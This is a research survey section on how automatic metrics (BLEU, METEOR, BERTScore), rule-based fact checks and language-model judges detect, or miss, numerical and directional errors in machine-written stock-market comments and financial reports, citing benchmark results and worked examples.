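BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. As Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, define it, each token in one text goes with the most similar token in the other:

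$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, (u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\, (u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are the vectors for the tokens in the reference, and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the vectors for the tokens in the generated text. All the vectors have length 1, so the inner product of two vectors is their cosine. Comparing vectors handles paraphrases much better than counting word overlap. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", a mistake BERTScore is meant to avoid.

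The same property makes it poor at detecting wrong facts. BERT learns its vectors by predicting missing words from their context, and "increase" and "decrease" fit into the same gaps, as do 312 and 213. If the vectors for "increase" and "decrease" have a similarity of 0.8 and the other 18 tokens still match almost perfectly, the average is about 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare tokens more influence. It might help a little with an unusual figure, although the model may split it into common pieces. It would help less with movement terms, which are among the most common words in market headlines.

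"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" also reports this problem. It ranks 560 German-to-English translations by similarity to the reference, once by human score and once by each metric, with rank 1 as the most similar. One translation changed a lack of knowledge of German to a lack of knowledge of English. It ranked 558 by human score but 131 by BERTScore. Another moved the closing of Hungary's border from Monday night to Tuesday. It ranked 413 by human score, but 135 by BERTScore and 55 by a sentence-level version of BLEU. BERTScore also underrated a translation that gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of 5ft 11in, ranking it 551 when the human scores ranked it 124.

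Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range, because even unrelated sentences have fairly similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling the scores so that random pairs of sentences score around zero on average. This makes the scores easier to read but leaves the order of systems unchanged, so it doesn't help BERTScore detect a wrong figure.

### Controlled tests with planted errors

Several groups have measured these effects by planting one error at a time in otherwise unchanged text. The most systematic test comes from Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*. They took 1,000 machine translations into English, from ten languages, and applied 35 kinds of change, most of them errors. For each kind they measured how far the score fell, as a share of the fall from deleting the whole translation:

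$$z = \frac{S(r, t) - S(r, t')}{S(r, t) - S(r, \text{empty})}$$

In this formula $S$ is the metric, $r$ the reference, $t$ the original translation and $t'$ the version with the error. The BERTScore results are below. The figures for antonyms and negation come secondhand from *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023).

| Change to the translation | Severity, as the researchers rated it | BERTScore sensitivity |
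|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | critical | 0.044 |
| Wrong gender of a pronoun | critical | 0.067 |
| Word replaced by its antonym | critical | 0.15 |
| Sentence negated | critical | 0.21 |
| Spaces added around punctuation | minor | 0.26 |
| Whole sentence in lower case | minor | 0.33 |

A wrong number lowers BERTScore by less than a twentieth of the drop for an empty text, while putting the sentence in lower case lowers it over seven times as much as the wrong number does. A reversed direction in a market comment is closest to the antonym row, so it probably lowers BERTScore more than a wrong figure does, but less than stray spaces do. These sentences had 15 to 25 words, and one wrong token would count for more in a shorter headline.

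BERTScore does very well on a simpler measure, which is how often a metric scores the damaged translation below the original. For critical errors, it did so 98% of the time, compared with 80% for BLEU and 83% for METEOR. Ties counted as failures, and the last two rows of the earlier table show why the overlap metrics can tie. But this test compares two versions of one sentence, and an evaluator of market comments rarely has such a pair. They have comments from different systems in different words, and the wording can easily affect the score more than the error does.

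Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, ran a similar test on financial text. Two sentences, one reporting a 2% revenue increase and the other a 20% increase, get a BERTScore of 0.97. BERTScore also rates "Revenue increased by 4%" as closer to "increased by 40%" (0.976) than to "increased by 3.56%" (0.964). Huang and colleagues say this happens because the model splits "3.56" into three tokens, so it has no representation of the value as a whole, and because the matching step pairs "4" with "40", which share a digit.

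They then changed the numbers in sentences from company filings, financial news and social media, and checked whether BERTScore fell as the numbers moved further from the original. When the changes were random, BERTScore ranked the nearest number above the farthest 92% of the time, better than the striking examples suggest. When the changes followed a rule, such as adding a decimal or altering the last digit, accuracy fell to 83%. When the near and far changes were made to different sentences, accuracy was 67% for random changes and 48% for rule-based ones, the latter no better than guessing. A version of BERT trained further on financial documents did almost exactly as well as the ordinary one.

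The 48% probably makes BERTScore look worse than it is. The correct order in that test depends on the raw difference between the two numerals, so a change of 50 in a price of 10,000 counts as larger than a change of 5 in a price of 20. One of the rules also rewrites 110 million as 0.11 billion, which greatly changes the numeral without changing the amount. The scores themselves are better evidence, since a metric that gives 0.97 to a tenfold error barely penalises it.

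Other tests have found similar weaknesses. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), which looks for changes that BERTScore fails to penalise, reports a sentence whose score rose by 0.28% when "seven" was replaced with "eight". Because the example came from a deliberate search, it shows that this can happen but not how often. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) looks at translations that seriously distort the sentiment of the original, an error comparable to reporting a market rise as a fall. Among translations from Arabic and Spanish, the distorted ones averaged only 7 points lower on METEOR and 8 points lower on BERTScore than those with the sentiment intact.

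Automatic scores may also miss invented reasons and omissions. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) finds that in data-to-text generation, most metrics fail to detect random text added to an output or names removed from it.

Retraining can fix some of this. The 2023 work on negation includes a retrained version of a metric called BLEURT, which reacts much more strongly to negations and antonyms than the original without getting worse on other errors. Such a metric could be better at catching "fell" where the reference has "rose", but it would still have no access to the prices.

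### Scores and a human judge on the same systems

Kawarada and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgments of market comments. They computed BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore for the fine-tuned BART model and for gpt-3.5-turbo with each of the ten price layouts. For the human evaluation, they chose the fine-tuned model and one prompt from each of four families of layout. A native Japanese speaker read 30 comments from each of these five systems and marked each comment as consistent or inconsistent with the reference comment, consulting the prices if needed.

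| System | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 11.41 | 30.90 | 75.94 | 7 | 23 |
| Row (table, one time per line) | 10.49 | 27.88 | 74.31 | 14 | 16 |
| Python dictionary | 10.41 | 28.25 | 74.56 | 12 | 18 |
| Direct (bare list of numbers) | 9.39 | 26.55 | 73.96 | 8 | 22 |
| English sentences | 9.10 | 26.95 | 74.52 | 12 | 18 |

The fine-tuned model had the best results on all three scores but the worst result from the judge. Only 7 of its 30 comments agreed with the reference, half as many as for the Row prompt. Across all the systems, many of the inconsistent comments reported a fall when the reference reported a rise, or the reverse.

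The disagreement is mostly about that one model. Among the four prompts, BLEU ranks Row first and the Python dictionary second. The judge also ranked Row first, with the Python dictionary tied for second. BLEU's only clear mistake is ranking the bare list above the English sentences. The scores seem better at comparing systems of the same kind than at comparing a fine-tuned model with a prompted one. But the exact order is uncertain because there was only one judge and 30 comments per system.

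Kawarada and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned the style of the references without learning to describe the movements accurately. They suggest that the prompted model followed the numbers better but had at most ten examples from which to learn the style. They did not test this explanation, which they note would require evaluating style and movements separately.

The fine-tuned model was trained on about 15,000 headlines from the same news desk, so it could reproduce their stock phrases, which supply most of the matching n-grams. Prompts without examples all had BLEU scores below 0.5, and adding five examples raised every score above 8. That gain probably came from better wording, because five headlines can show a model how a headline is written but are unlikely to have made it so much better at reading prices.

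Added causes may also help explain the low verdict. The fine-tuned model had learned to add them, like the Wall Street declines and profit-taking in its midday headline. A judge who compares a comment with its reference might mark an added cause as inconsistent even where the direction is right. The published counts do not separate added causes from wrong directions.

The DataTales benchmark of longer market reports provides some independent support. Yang and colleagues use BLEU there explicitly as a measure of style, and measure accuracy separately. They give a model a human-written report up to the point where a figure appears, and check whether the model supplies the right figure. These are the results when the models had a week of price data:

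| Model | BLEU | Figures correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.04 | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.32 | 14.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.34 | 11.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 10.47 | 11.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.11 | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 10.66 | 12.3% |

GPT-4 had the lowest BLEU score and by far the highest accuracy. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model tripled its BLEU score but barely changed its accuracy. We would expect both results if BLEU mainly reflects style.

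BLEU and accuracy can rise together. With only the same day's prices, the fine-tuned 13B model had both the best BLEU (14.13) and the best accuracy (28.9%, narrowly ahead of GPT-4). GPT-4's BLEU was low partly because its reports were about three times as long as those of the fine-tuned models, and every extra sentence adds n-grams that the reference is unlikely to contain. Still, given these results, a rise in either BLEU or accuracy can't be treated as evidence of a rise in the other.

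### When a difference in scores means something

The main argument for automatic scores is that a program can score thousands of comments in minutes, at almost no cost, and give the same result every time. Banerjee and Lavie emphasise that developers can therefore use such scores continually while they build a system, which nobody could afford to do with human judges.

The scores have also ranked translation systems well. Across seven Chinese-to-English systems, Banerjee and Lavie found a correlation with human ratings of 0.817 for BLEU and 0.964 for METEOR, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues report BLEU correlations of about 0.95 or higher in both directions for six of the seven language pairs in a 2018 competition. The exception was Turkish. For the five systems translating it into English, the correlation was only 0.66 for BLEU and 0.50 for BERTScore. With so few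 systems, misjudging one can sharply lower the correlation, much as happens with the fine-tuned model in the market-comment experiment.

One result on market comments favours these scores. Kawarada, Ishigaki and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration Selection Strategies for Numerical Time Series Data-to-Text*, asked two judges which of two comments was more correct. The judges ranked three systems in the same order as BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore did, and this time the fine-tuned model beat a prompt with random examples.

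The human ratings that Banerjee and Lavie used for these correlations were averages of adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency, each on a scale of 1 to 5. A fluent text with one wrong number could do quite well on both. The high correlations are also for whole systems. For individual sentences, METEOR's correlation with the same kind of rating was 0.347 for Arabic and 0.331 for Chinese, so the score accounted for about a tenth of the variation. An evaluator who uses METEOR or BLEU to find the wrong comments in a batch will miss many and flag many accurate ones.

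A difference between two systems is easiest to interpret when both were scored on the same test set with the same software. Even the formula can vary. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) reports that a simplified version of BLEU agreed with human judgements better than the standard one. The difference should also be larger than the variation between runs. Kawarada and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on which examples they put in the prompt, so they repeated each experiment ten times and published the averages. Without the spread around those averages, a reader can't tell whether 10.49 for the Row prompt is really better than 10.41 for the Python dictionary.

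The size of a BERTScore difference is especially hard to judge. In the same experiment, one prompt without examples produced text that shared almost nothing with the references (BLEU 0.01) but still had a BERTScore of 60.30. The best system scored 75.94. The ten prompts with ten examples each scored between 73.65 and 74.56, which is very close together on that scale.

A large fall in BLEU from one version of a system to the next is a good reason to check its output, because something in the format or wording has probably broken. A rise is weak evidence that the facts have improved. Evaluators can test this on their own data by reversing every movement term in a copy of a system's output, such as changing "rose" to "fell", and scoring it again. If the score drops by less than the gap between two competing systems, a system could outscore its competitor while getting every direction wrong.

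## What automatic fact checks find and what they miss

A check that compares the text with the prices can catch errors that barely change BLEU or BERTScore, but it can also flag accurate statements. Its precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and its recall is the share of real errors that it reports. Readers need both figures, because a check could get perfect recall by flagging every comment.

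Li and Liu sort invented content into three levels by how hard it is to detect. Amounts with a currency sign are the easiest, because a program can find them with a simple search pattern. Other numbers, such as percentages or counts of days, are harder because they come in more forms. Claims without numbers, such as "stable debt", are the hardest, because a program has nothing definite to search for. One market comment can contain all three kinds of claim, for example a gain of 421 yen, the first rise in three days, and buying across a wide range of stocks.

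### Movement terms and times

Movement terms are an exception to this ranking. "Rebounded" contains no number, but a program can check it easily because it is defined exactly by two price changes. The check requires only a list of terms and a way to decide which one is right. Researchers on the Nikkei task, including Murakami and colleagues and Hamazono and colleagues, scored movement terms and time expressions separately from the rest of the wording.

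A check can take the correct term from the reference comment, but then it repeats any errors in the reference. For example, the late headline from 9:19 still reported a rebound, so the check would mark a system wrong for correctly reporting a fall at that moment.

Working out the right term from the prices avoids this problem. Ten of the eleven comments for the midday break at 16,349 yen were faulty, and this check would catch nine of them. It would miss only the comment that had the right term but described a 421-yen gain as "over 200 yen". Checking only the size of the change would miss six of the ten, because they correctly gave it as 421 yen but had the wrong movement term.

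Time expressions tell the program which price to use, as with the 9:05 headline that reported the gain at the opening.

Word lists work less well on longer reports in English. In one human-written report in the DataTales benchmark, the S&P 500 is described as "finishing little changed on the day, erasing strong gains". A program that searches for "gains" would wrongly record a rise in the index. The same report describes the Nasdaq 100 as rallying "despite a slump on Friday", so the program also has to match each word to the right day.

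### Recomputing the figures

To check a figure, a program first finds it in the text. The hard part is working out which index and day the figure refers to, and whether it is a level, a change or a percentage. The program then calculates that quantity from the data and compares the result with the figure in the text, allowing for rounding.

Yang and colleagues print the prices and several machine-written reports for the US market on 24 January 2023, so we can try this by hand. In one report, Claude 3 Opus wrote that the S&P 500 gained 15.21 points, or 0.38%, and finished at 4,016.95. The table gives the prices for four indices, with each day's change calculated in two ways.

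| Index | Previous close | Open | Close | Change from previous close | Change from open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 4,019.81 | 4,001.74 | 4,016.95 | −2.86 (−0.07%) | +15.21 (+0.38%) |
| Nasdaq Composite | 11,364.41 | 11,304.13 | 11,334.27 | −30.14 (−0.27%) | +30.14 (+0.27%) |
| Dow Jones | 33,629.56 | 33,444.72 | 33,733.96 | +104.40 (+0.31%) | +289.24 (+0.86%) |
| Russell 2000 | 1,890.77 | 1,887.81 | 1,885.61 | −5.16 (−0.27%) | −2.20 (−0.12%) |

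The closing level is right, and 15.21 is the correct difference between the close and that morning's opening value. But market reports normally measure a day's change from the previous close, and by that convention the index fell 2.86 points. The model could not calculate this because its prompt contained only that day's prices. The 15.21 figure agrees with the input, but a reader would wrongly take it to mean that the index rose on the day.

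Even with a week of earlier prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated the "daily change" inconsistently across the four indices. It measured the Nasdaq and the Dow from the previous close, but the S&P 500 and the Russell 2000 from the opening price.

A program that looks for a number among the values it can calculate, without working out what the number refers to, would accept the S&P 500's stated 0.38% gain. Even if it calculated only changes from the previous close, it would find a match in the consumer staples sector, which rose 0.38% that day, from 761.11 to 764.03.

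The Nasdaq opened 60.28 points below its previous close and ended the day 30.14 points below it, which was also 30.14 points above its opening value. Claude 3 Opus reported a rise of 30.14 points. A check that compared this figure with the change from the previous close but ignored the sign would mark it correct, although the index had fallen.

Such matches are fairly likely. On that day, the four indices and eleven sectors in the data give 17 different percentages between 0.01% and 1%, counting both ways of measuring and ignoring signs. A figure picked at random from that range would match one of them about one time in six.

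A loose allowance for rounding makes this worse. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B wrote that the Dow had risen to 33,277, when it had closed at 33,733.96. With a tolerance of 0.1% and no check of the date, the figure matches the 18 January close of 33,296.96. Basing the tolerance on the precision of the printed number is safer. A level given in whole points should be within half a point of the true value. By that rule, 33,277 matches none of the Dow's values for the week.

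A program also has to compare the figures with the words around them. GPT-4 wrote that the Russell 2000 had declined over the week, and gave its closing values as 1,854.36 on 18 January and 1,885.61 on 24 January. The second value is higher, so the index rose, but both closing values are right, and a check of each number by itself would find nothing wrong.

Some numbers have no counterpart in the data, such as the expected interest-rate rise of 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) that Claude 3 Opus also mentioned. The program can only report that it found no match, which makes the claim a hallucination but not necessarily a factual error. The data can also be wrong. For consumer staples, the table gives a high for the day (764.03) that is lower than the opening value (767.08), which is impossible.

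Recomputing can therefore check currency amounts and many other numbers, if the program identifies the right index, day and starting point. It can't check a claim like "cautious optimism", which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to sum up the same day.

### Completing the number in a human sentence

In the numeric test in DataTales, a model fills in the figures of a human-written report. The test doesn't require working out what each number refers to, because the human writer has already decided that. For example, if the text so far is "The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by", the right answer might be 1.2%. After each answer, the program restores the writer's original figure and goes on to the next number.

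A week of prices should let a model calculate more of the figures than the same day's prices alone, but it helped only GPT-4. Llama 2 13B without fine-tuning fell from 20.7% correct to 7.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the right value is harder to find in a larger table. All of these models are now several generations old.

No model got more than 29% of the figures right, but this score doesn't show how many figures in the models' own reports were false. In free text, a model can include only figures that it can copy, such as closing levels. In the test, it has to complete whatever the human wrote, which may depend on data it doesn't have. One human report, for example, gives analysts' forecast for the next interest-rate rise, which no table of past prices contains. A model can also lose the mark for a correct answer in another form, such as the Dow's fall in points instead of per cent.

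The test also misses errors that would appear in free text. The words "fell by" already give the direction, so the model can't reverse it. The program restores the human figure each time, which keeps one wrong number from leading to another. The test covers only numbers, so it does not detect invented causes.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test resembles a continuation exercise, and say they chose it because no reliable automatic method existed for free text. They also checked sentences from freely written reports by hand. Statements about short-term trends were right 52% of the time, compared with 17.6% for medium-term trends and 0% for long-term trends. The models often described the longer trends without having the price history for them.

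### Extracting facts with a trained model

Checking free text requires working out what each number refers to, which a trained model can attempt. Relation Generation, a 2017 metric for machine-written basketball reports, uses such a model to extract facts. From "Solomon Hill scored 30 points", the model produces a record of the player, the number and the type of statistic. A program then looks for the same record in the game data.

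Many researchers had used the metric, and some systems scored above 90% on it. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) tested an extended version that could also check days of the week and the teams' next opponents. They ran it on 21 reports in which human judges had marked 418 errors.

| Type of error | Errors marked by the judges | Recall | Precision |
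|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 184 | 34% | 57% |
| Wrong name | 105 | 39% | 76% |
| All other types | 129 | 0% | – |

The metric found roughly 104 of the 418 errors, or a quarter, so a system could score above 90% on it and still make many errors. The three systems in this test averaged between 15 and 21 errors per report.

The metric missed some errors because the game data did not contain the facts in the form the text used. One report said a team led 64-52 in "the first half alone", but the data give points for each quarter, so the metric would have had to add two quarters to detect that the score was wrong. Another report credited a player with 37 points over two games when he had scored 33, and the metric had no data on the earlier game.

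Market comments contain many similar claims. For example, "the first rise in three days" depends on several closing prices, none of which appear in the text. An extraction model would need a record type for each such claim and code to calculate it.

### The 2021 shared task

A year later, Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, published the results of a competition to find better checks. Four teams received 60 basketball reports with the errors marked, built their systems and ran them on 30 new reports, which contained 622 errors. Systems earned credit for locating errors, not for judging a report as a whole. A statement counted as an error if it was false in the real world.

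The best automatic entry came from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University. It uses a rule-based program to write many simple, true sentences from the game data. For each sentence in the report being checked, it picks the true sentences closest in meaning. A language model trained on marked errors then compares them with the report's sentence and labels the wrong words.

The Laval University team entered a hybrid method: rules and classifiers highlighted suspicious words, then one person, guided by the highlights, marked the errors. The results for these two entries are below, in percent.

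| Type of error | Charles–Pompeu Fabra: recall | Precision | Laval, with a person: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 75 | 85 | 92 | 94 |
| Number | 78 | 75 | 86 | 88 |
| Word | 51 | 48 | 68 | 73 |
| Misleading in context | 0 | – | 75 | 40 |
| Not checkable | 0 | – | 24 | 39 |
| All errors | 69 | 76 | 84 | 88 |

The automatic entry was about twice as good as Relation Generation at finding number errors, although the two tests used different reports. It did much worse on wrong words, such as "out-scored" for a team that had scored less. These are the closest equivalent to movement terms. It found no misleading statements, partly because it checked each sentence separately. Such a statement might give a player's points correctly but imply that he played for the other team.

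The remaining automatic entries were weaker. The National Institute of Japanese Literature entered a set of rules and classifiers, the only entry that also used the human reference texts. It had a recall of 52% and a precision of 49%. Eurecom's system turned claims into database queries, which is close to recomputing figures, but it found only 8% of all errors and 21% of the number errors. Laval's highlights alone had a recall of 50% and a precision of 33%, so the person who worked from them greatly improved the results.

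All the automatic entries missed the same 84 errors. Thomson and Reiter sorted these by the kind of sentence they were in:

| Kind of sentence | Errors that every automatic entry missed |
|---|---|
| Simple statement, such as one player's figures given to another | 27 |
| Comparison of two teams | 26 |
| "The only other player to…" | 14 |
| Needs data from outside the game | 11 |
| Describes a group of players | 6 |

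At least one automatic entry found each of the other 538 errors, or 86%, slightly more than the Laval hybrid found. But a check that combined all the entries would also combine their false alarms, and someone would have to sort through them.

Plain numbers made up a third of all the errors but only 8% of those that every entry missed. Thomson and Reiter expect the difficult errors to become more important as systems make fewer simple ones.

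The word "only" is also hard to check in market reports. In the report for 24 January 2023, Claude 3 Opus wrote that "Consumer Discretionary was the only sector in the red". But five of the eleven sectors fell from the previous close, and consumer discretionary itself rose if measured from the opening. To check this sentence, a program must treat "only" as a claim about all eleven sectors.

### Language models as judges

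A general language model can read a whole text alongside the data and needs no list of terms or record types, so it is the only kind of check described here that can attempt all three levels, including claims without numbers. Evaluators often use one as a model judge. Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well such models find errors in financial documents. Neither uses market comments, but both reveal problems that could easily arise when evaluating them.

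*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a company's financial statements were consistent. Panda copied the statements of 43 large US companies and changed one figure in each altered copy, in most cases by between 0.5% and 20%. The models received a checklist of accounting relationships to work through. The main comparison used 62 altered statements and the 43 clean ones.

| System | Altered statements flagged (of 62) | Clean statements flagged (of 43) |
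|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | 32 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 62 | 43 |

Seven models flagged every statement, so their flags did not help the user tell correct statements from wrong ones. Several were newer than Claude Sonnet 4, the only model to separate the two groups perfectly. The seven also agreed on every statement, so agreement between model judges does not prove that they are right.

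Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that in 39 of them the model had calculated a real difference but mistook it for an error. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference was other current assets that the statement didn't list. The checklist may have encouraged this mistake by presenting simplified sums as if they should always hold. Panda used one prompt for the main comparison and doesn't claim that the models would do as badly with another.

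The fixed rules had the same difficulty. The program gave no false alarms when it checked 15 relationships that always hold in the clean data, but it found only 52.8% of the errors in the full benchmark. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, it found every error but also flagged every clean statement.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also partly due to how the benchmark was built. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and those decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered figures, the model found 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm. Errors planted to test a check should therefore look like the other figures.

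An evaluator should also include plenty of accurate comments in the test, because precision depends on how common errors are. In this sample, where 59% of the statements contained an error, Gemma 3 27B had a precision of 78%. If a model judge with the same detection and false-alarm rates checked 1,000 comments, of which 50 were wrong, it would flag 25 of the wrong ones and about 199 accurate ones. Only about one in nine flagged comments would be wrong.

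FinED-Bench sets a harder task, in which a model must quote each wrong sentence and name the type of error. To build it, He, Gu and colleagues planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese (*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, 2026). The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

GPT-4o had the best F1 on the main set, at 48.3%, with a recall of 67% and a precision of 38%. In one false alarm, it flagged the year in "first-quarter report for 2025" as an impossible date. Two finance students who checked a sample of 100 documents averaged an F1 of 63.6%. They missed many errors but were usually right about those they reported. On an English set of 56 documents, GPT-5 reached an F1 of 53.4%.

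Calculation errors, probably the most relevant type for market reports, were among the hardest to find. GPT-4o found 22% of them, and only 6% of its reports of such errors were correct. Qwen3-14B reported fewer and found 13% of them, but 43% of its reports were correct. Ordinary code could check many of these calculations.

The scores may be slightly too high or too low. GPT-4o wrote the planted errors and helped to filter them, which could favour it as a judge. But a model loses precision if it finds an unrecorded error that was already in the document. This could happen, since He et al. counted 187 errors in 50 real financial documents. Most of the models are also old, and GPT-5 has several successors.

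Splitting the documents into pieces did not improve the results overall. With examples in the prompt and all error types in one request, Qwen3-14B had an F1 of 42.6% on whole documents and 28.1% on pieces. It found more of the errors when it checked pieces, but its precision fell from 46% to 19%. A statement can look wrong when the passage that explains it is missing.

### How closely model judges agree with people

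Planted errors may differ from those that systems make on their own. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, compared a model judge with people on errors that systems had made on their own. GPT-5.1 and three human judges marked errors in 240 texts from four systems, covering five kinds of data. For each kind of data, the researchers correlated GPT-5.1's average error counts for the four systems with the human judges' averages.

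| Kind of text | Correlation, all errors | Wrong facts | Misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone descriptions | 0.94 | 1.00 | −0.32 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.94 | 0.73 | −0.42 |
| Chart captions | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Wikidata descriptions | 0.83 | −0.18 | 0.67 |
| Ice hockey summaries | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Song and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 reliably reproduces the human ranking of systems. The correlations for all errors are encouraging, especially for weather forecasts and chart captions, which are closest to market comments because both can describe a series of values over time. But each correlation is based on only four systems, so it would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the five does.

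A high correlation between averages also doesn't mean that the model and the people marked the same errors. A model judge that reported twice as many errors as the people for every system would have a correlation of 1. Song and colleagues did not measure agreement on error spans (the exact words marked as wrong), as the 2021 shared task had. Their results therefore give some support to using GPT-5.1 to rank systems, but much less to using it to decide which comments need correcting.

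The instructions given to an automatic judge also matter. In DataTales, GPT-4 compared machine-written reports with human ones and chose the more insightful. Its instructions did not mention accuracy, so such a preference can't replace a fact check. Its preference for the machine's reports rose with their length, with a correlation of 0.79 across 12 set-ups. It preferred the reports of an untuned Llama 2 7B, given the same day's prices, in 62% of cases. That model's report for 24 January 2023 described the Dow "plummeting over 900 points" before a partial recovery, but the day's high and low were only 472 points apart.

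A model judge's marks are least certain for claims without numbers. In the table, the correlations for misleading statements range from −0.42 to 0.94, and the human judges also agreed poorly with each other about these statements. If people can't agree on whether a statement misleads, we can't use their marks to tell whether the model judge is right.

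## Deciding what judges check against and what they are asked

Two careful judges can disagree about a market comment because one compared it with the human-written headline and the other with the prices. To prevent much of this disagreement, instructions must specify which record counts as the truth, how to interpret the standard phrases of market news, and what kind of answer judges should give. Published evaluations of market comments differ on all three, so "correct" can mean different things in different papers.

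### Three standards of truth

A judge can check a comment against the reference comment, the system's input data, or what really happened. These can differ widely. At 9:19 on 29 January, a headline still reported the opening rebound, although the index stood at 17,039 yen, 2 yen below the previous close. The index had also fallen the day before. An earlier headline, at 9:05, mentioned that Toyota's share price was up.

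Suppose that a system writes this for 9:19: "Nikkei 225 continues to fall, down 2 yen at 17,039; Toyota rose in early trading."

| Standard | The 2-yen fall | Toyota's rise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference comment | conflicts with "rebound" | not mentioned | inconsistent |
| Input data | correct | not in the data | partly unsupported |
| What happened | correct | correct, if the 9:05 headline is right | accurate |

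Even the first verdict depends on the judge, because a careful judge might notice that the reference describes the opening, so both comments can be true.

For levels and price changes, the last two standards nearly always agree, because the input is a record of what happened. They differ when the data contain an error or when a comment goes beyond the prices. The choice between them therefore matters mainly for claims about causes and outside events.

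The reference is the weakest of the three because headlines for the same market opening can differ, as they do in the 2021 paper by Hamazono and colleagues. If the reference is the headline reporting a 9-yen rise, a judge would probably reject "up over 100 yen". If it is the headline that gives no figures, the judge could not catch an opening level that was wrong by 500 yen.

References can also contain errors. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, had people check 40 human-written basketball reports. The checkers found 63 errors, or 1.58 per report, and 3.25 statements per report that they could not check. One writer credited a player with 43 minutes on court instead of 34, and others had apparently copied a figure from the next row or column. A one-sentence headline has less room for mistakes, but its writers are also in a hurry.

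When Kawarada and colleagues compared price layouts, their judge checked comments against the reference and consulted the prices only if needed. The published instructions don't cover a true comment about something the reference leaves out, so the judge could have counted it as inconsistent. The fine-tuned model's 23 inconsistent comments may therefore not all be false, although a reversed direction would usually be an error by any of the three standards.

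### The real world or the input data

Thomson and Reiter ask their judges whether statements are true in the real world. Their main argument is that a good summary goes beyond its data. Suppose the data list a basketball game as a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies but don't give the city. A report that places the game in Memphis will be right except in rare cases, such as games the league stages abroad. Judges who checked only against the data would count the statement as an error every time, penalising the system for the kind of inference that makes a text more useful than a table.

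They also have practical reasons. A judge who knows the sport can use familiar websites and doesn't have to find out whether each fact was in the input. If the systems being compared received different data, the judges would need a separate display for each. Thomson and colleagues add that some systems draw on databases, free text or the whole internet, so nobody can specify the input. This applies to the research agents described earlier, which search the web before they write a financial report.

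Checking a report against the system's input data exposes lucky guesses. One basketball system had no information about future games but wrote that the Suns would next play away against the Boston Celtics. Thomson and Reiter call this pure hallucination, though they don't count it as an error if the fixture is right. That seems acceptable for a reader of that one report, but their standard is a poor way to predict how accurate the system will be next week.

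The evaluation by Aoki and colleagues quantifies the difference. Their finance expert judged comments written by humans, by the model described earlier that received only Nikkei prices, and by a second model that received ten data series, including foreign stock indices and exchange rates. The expert checked mentions of outside information against those ten series.

| Source of 100 comments | With an outside mention | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
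|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 46 | 5 | 0 | 41 |
| Model with Nikkei prices only | 49 | 13 | 9 | 27 |
| Model with all ten series | 54 | 11 | 2 | 41 |

The model with less data made more correct mentions than the other model, 13 against 11. But of the mentions the expert could judge true or false, only 13 of its 22 (59%) were correct, compared with 11 of 13 (85%) for the other model. The input-data standard counts all 49 mentions by the model with less data as hallucinations, which describes that model better because its input gave no basis for them.

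A news desk deciding whether to publish a comment needs to know if it is true. A developer also needs to know where its statements came from. Judges can record both with little extra work, because they need to trace the source only of statements that go beyond the prices.

*FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to questions about financial reports, separates the standards in a similar way, with one score for agreement with a known answer, one for correct figures and one for whether the reports support each claim. GPT-4o and two annotators with finance backgrounds rated the same 50 answers. The correlation between the model's ratings and the annotators' was about 0.81 for the first two scores but only 0.63 for support. Support may be harder to judge, though a correlation can also be low because most answers deserve similar scores.

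### Rules for market wording

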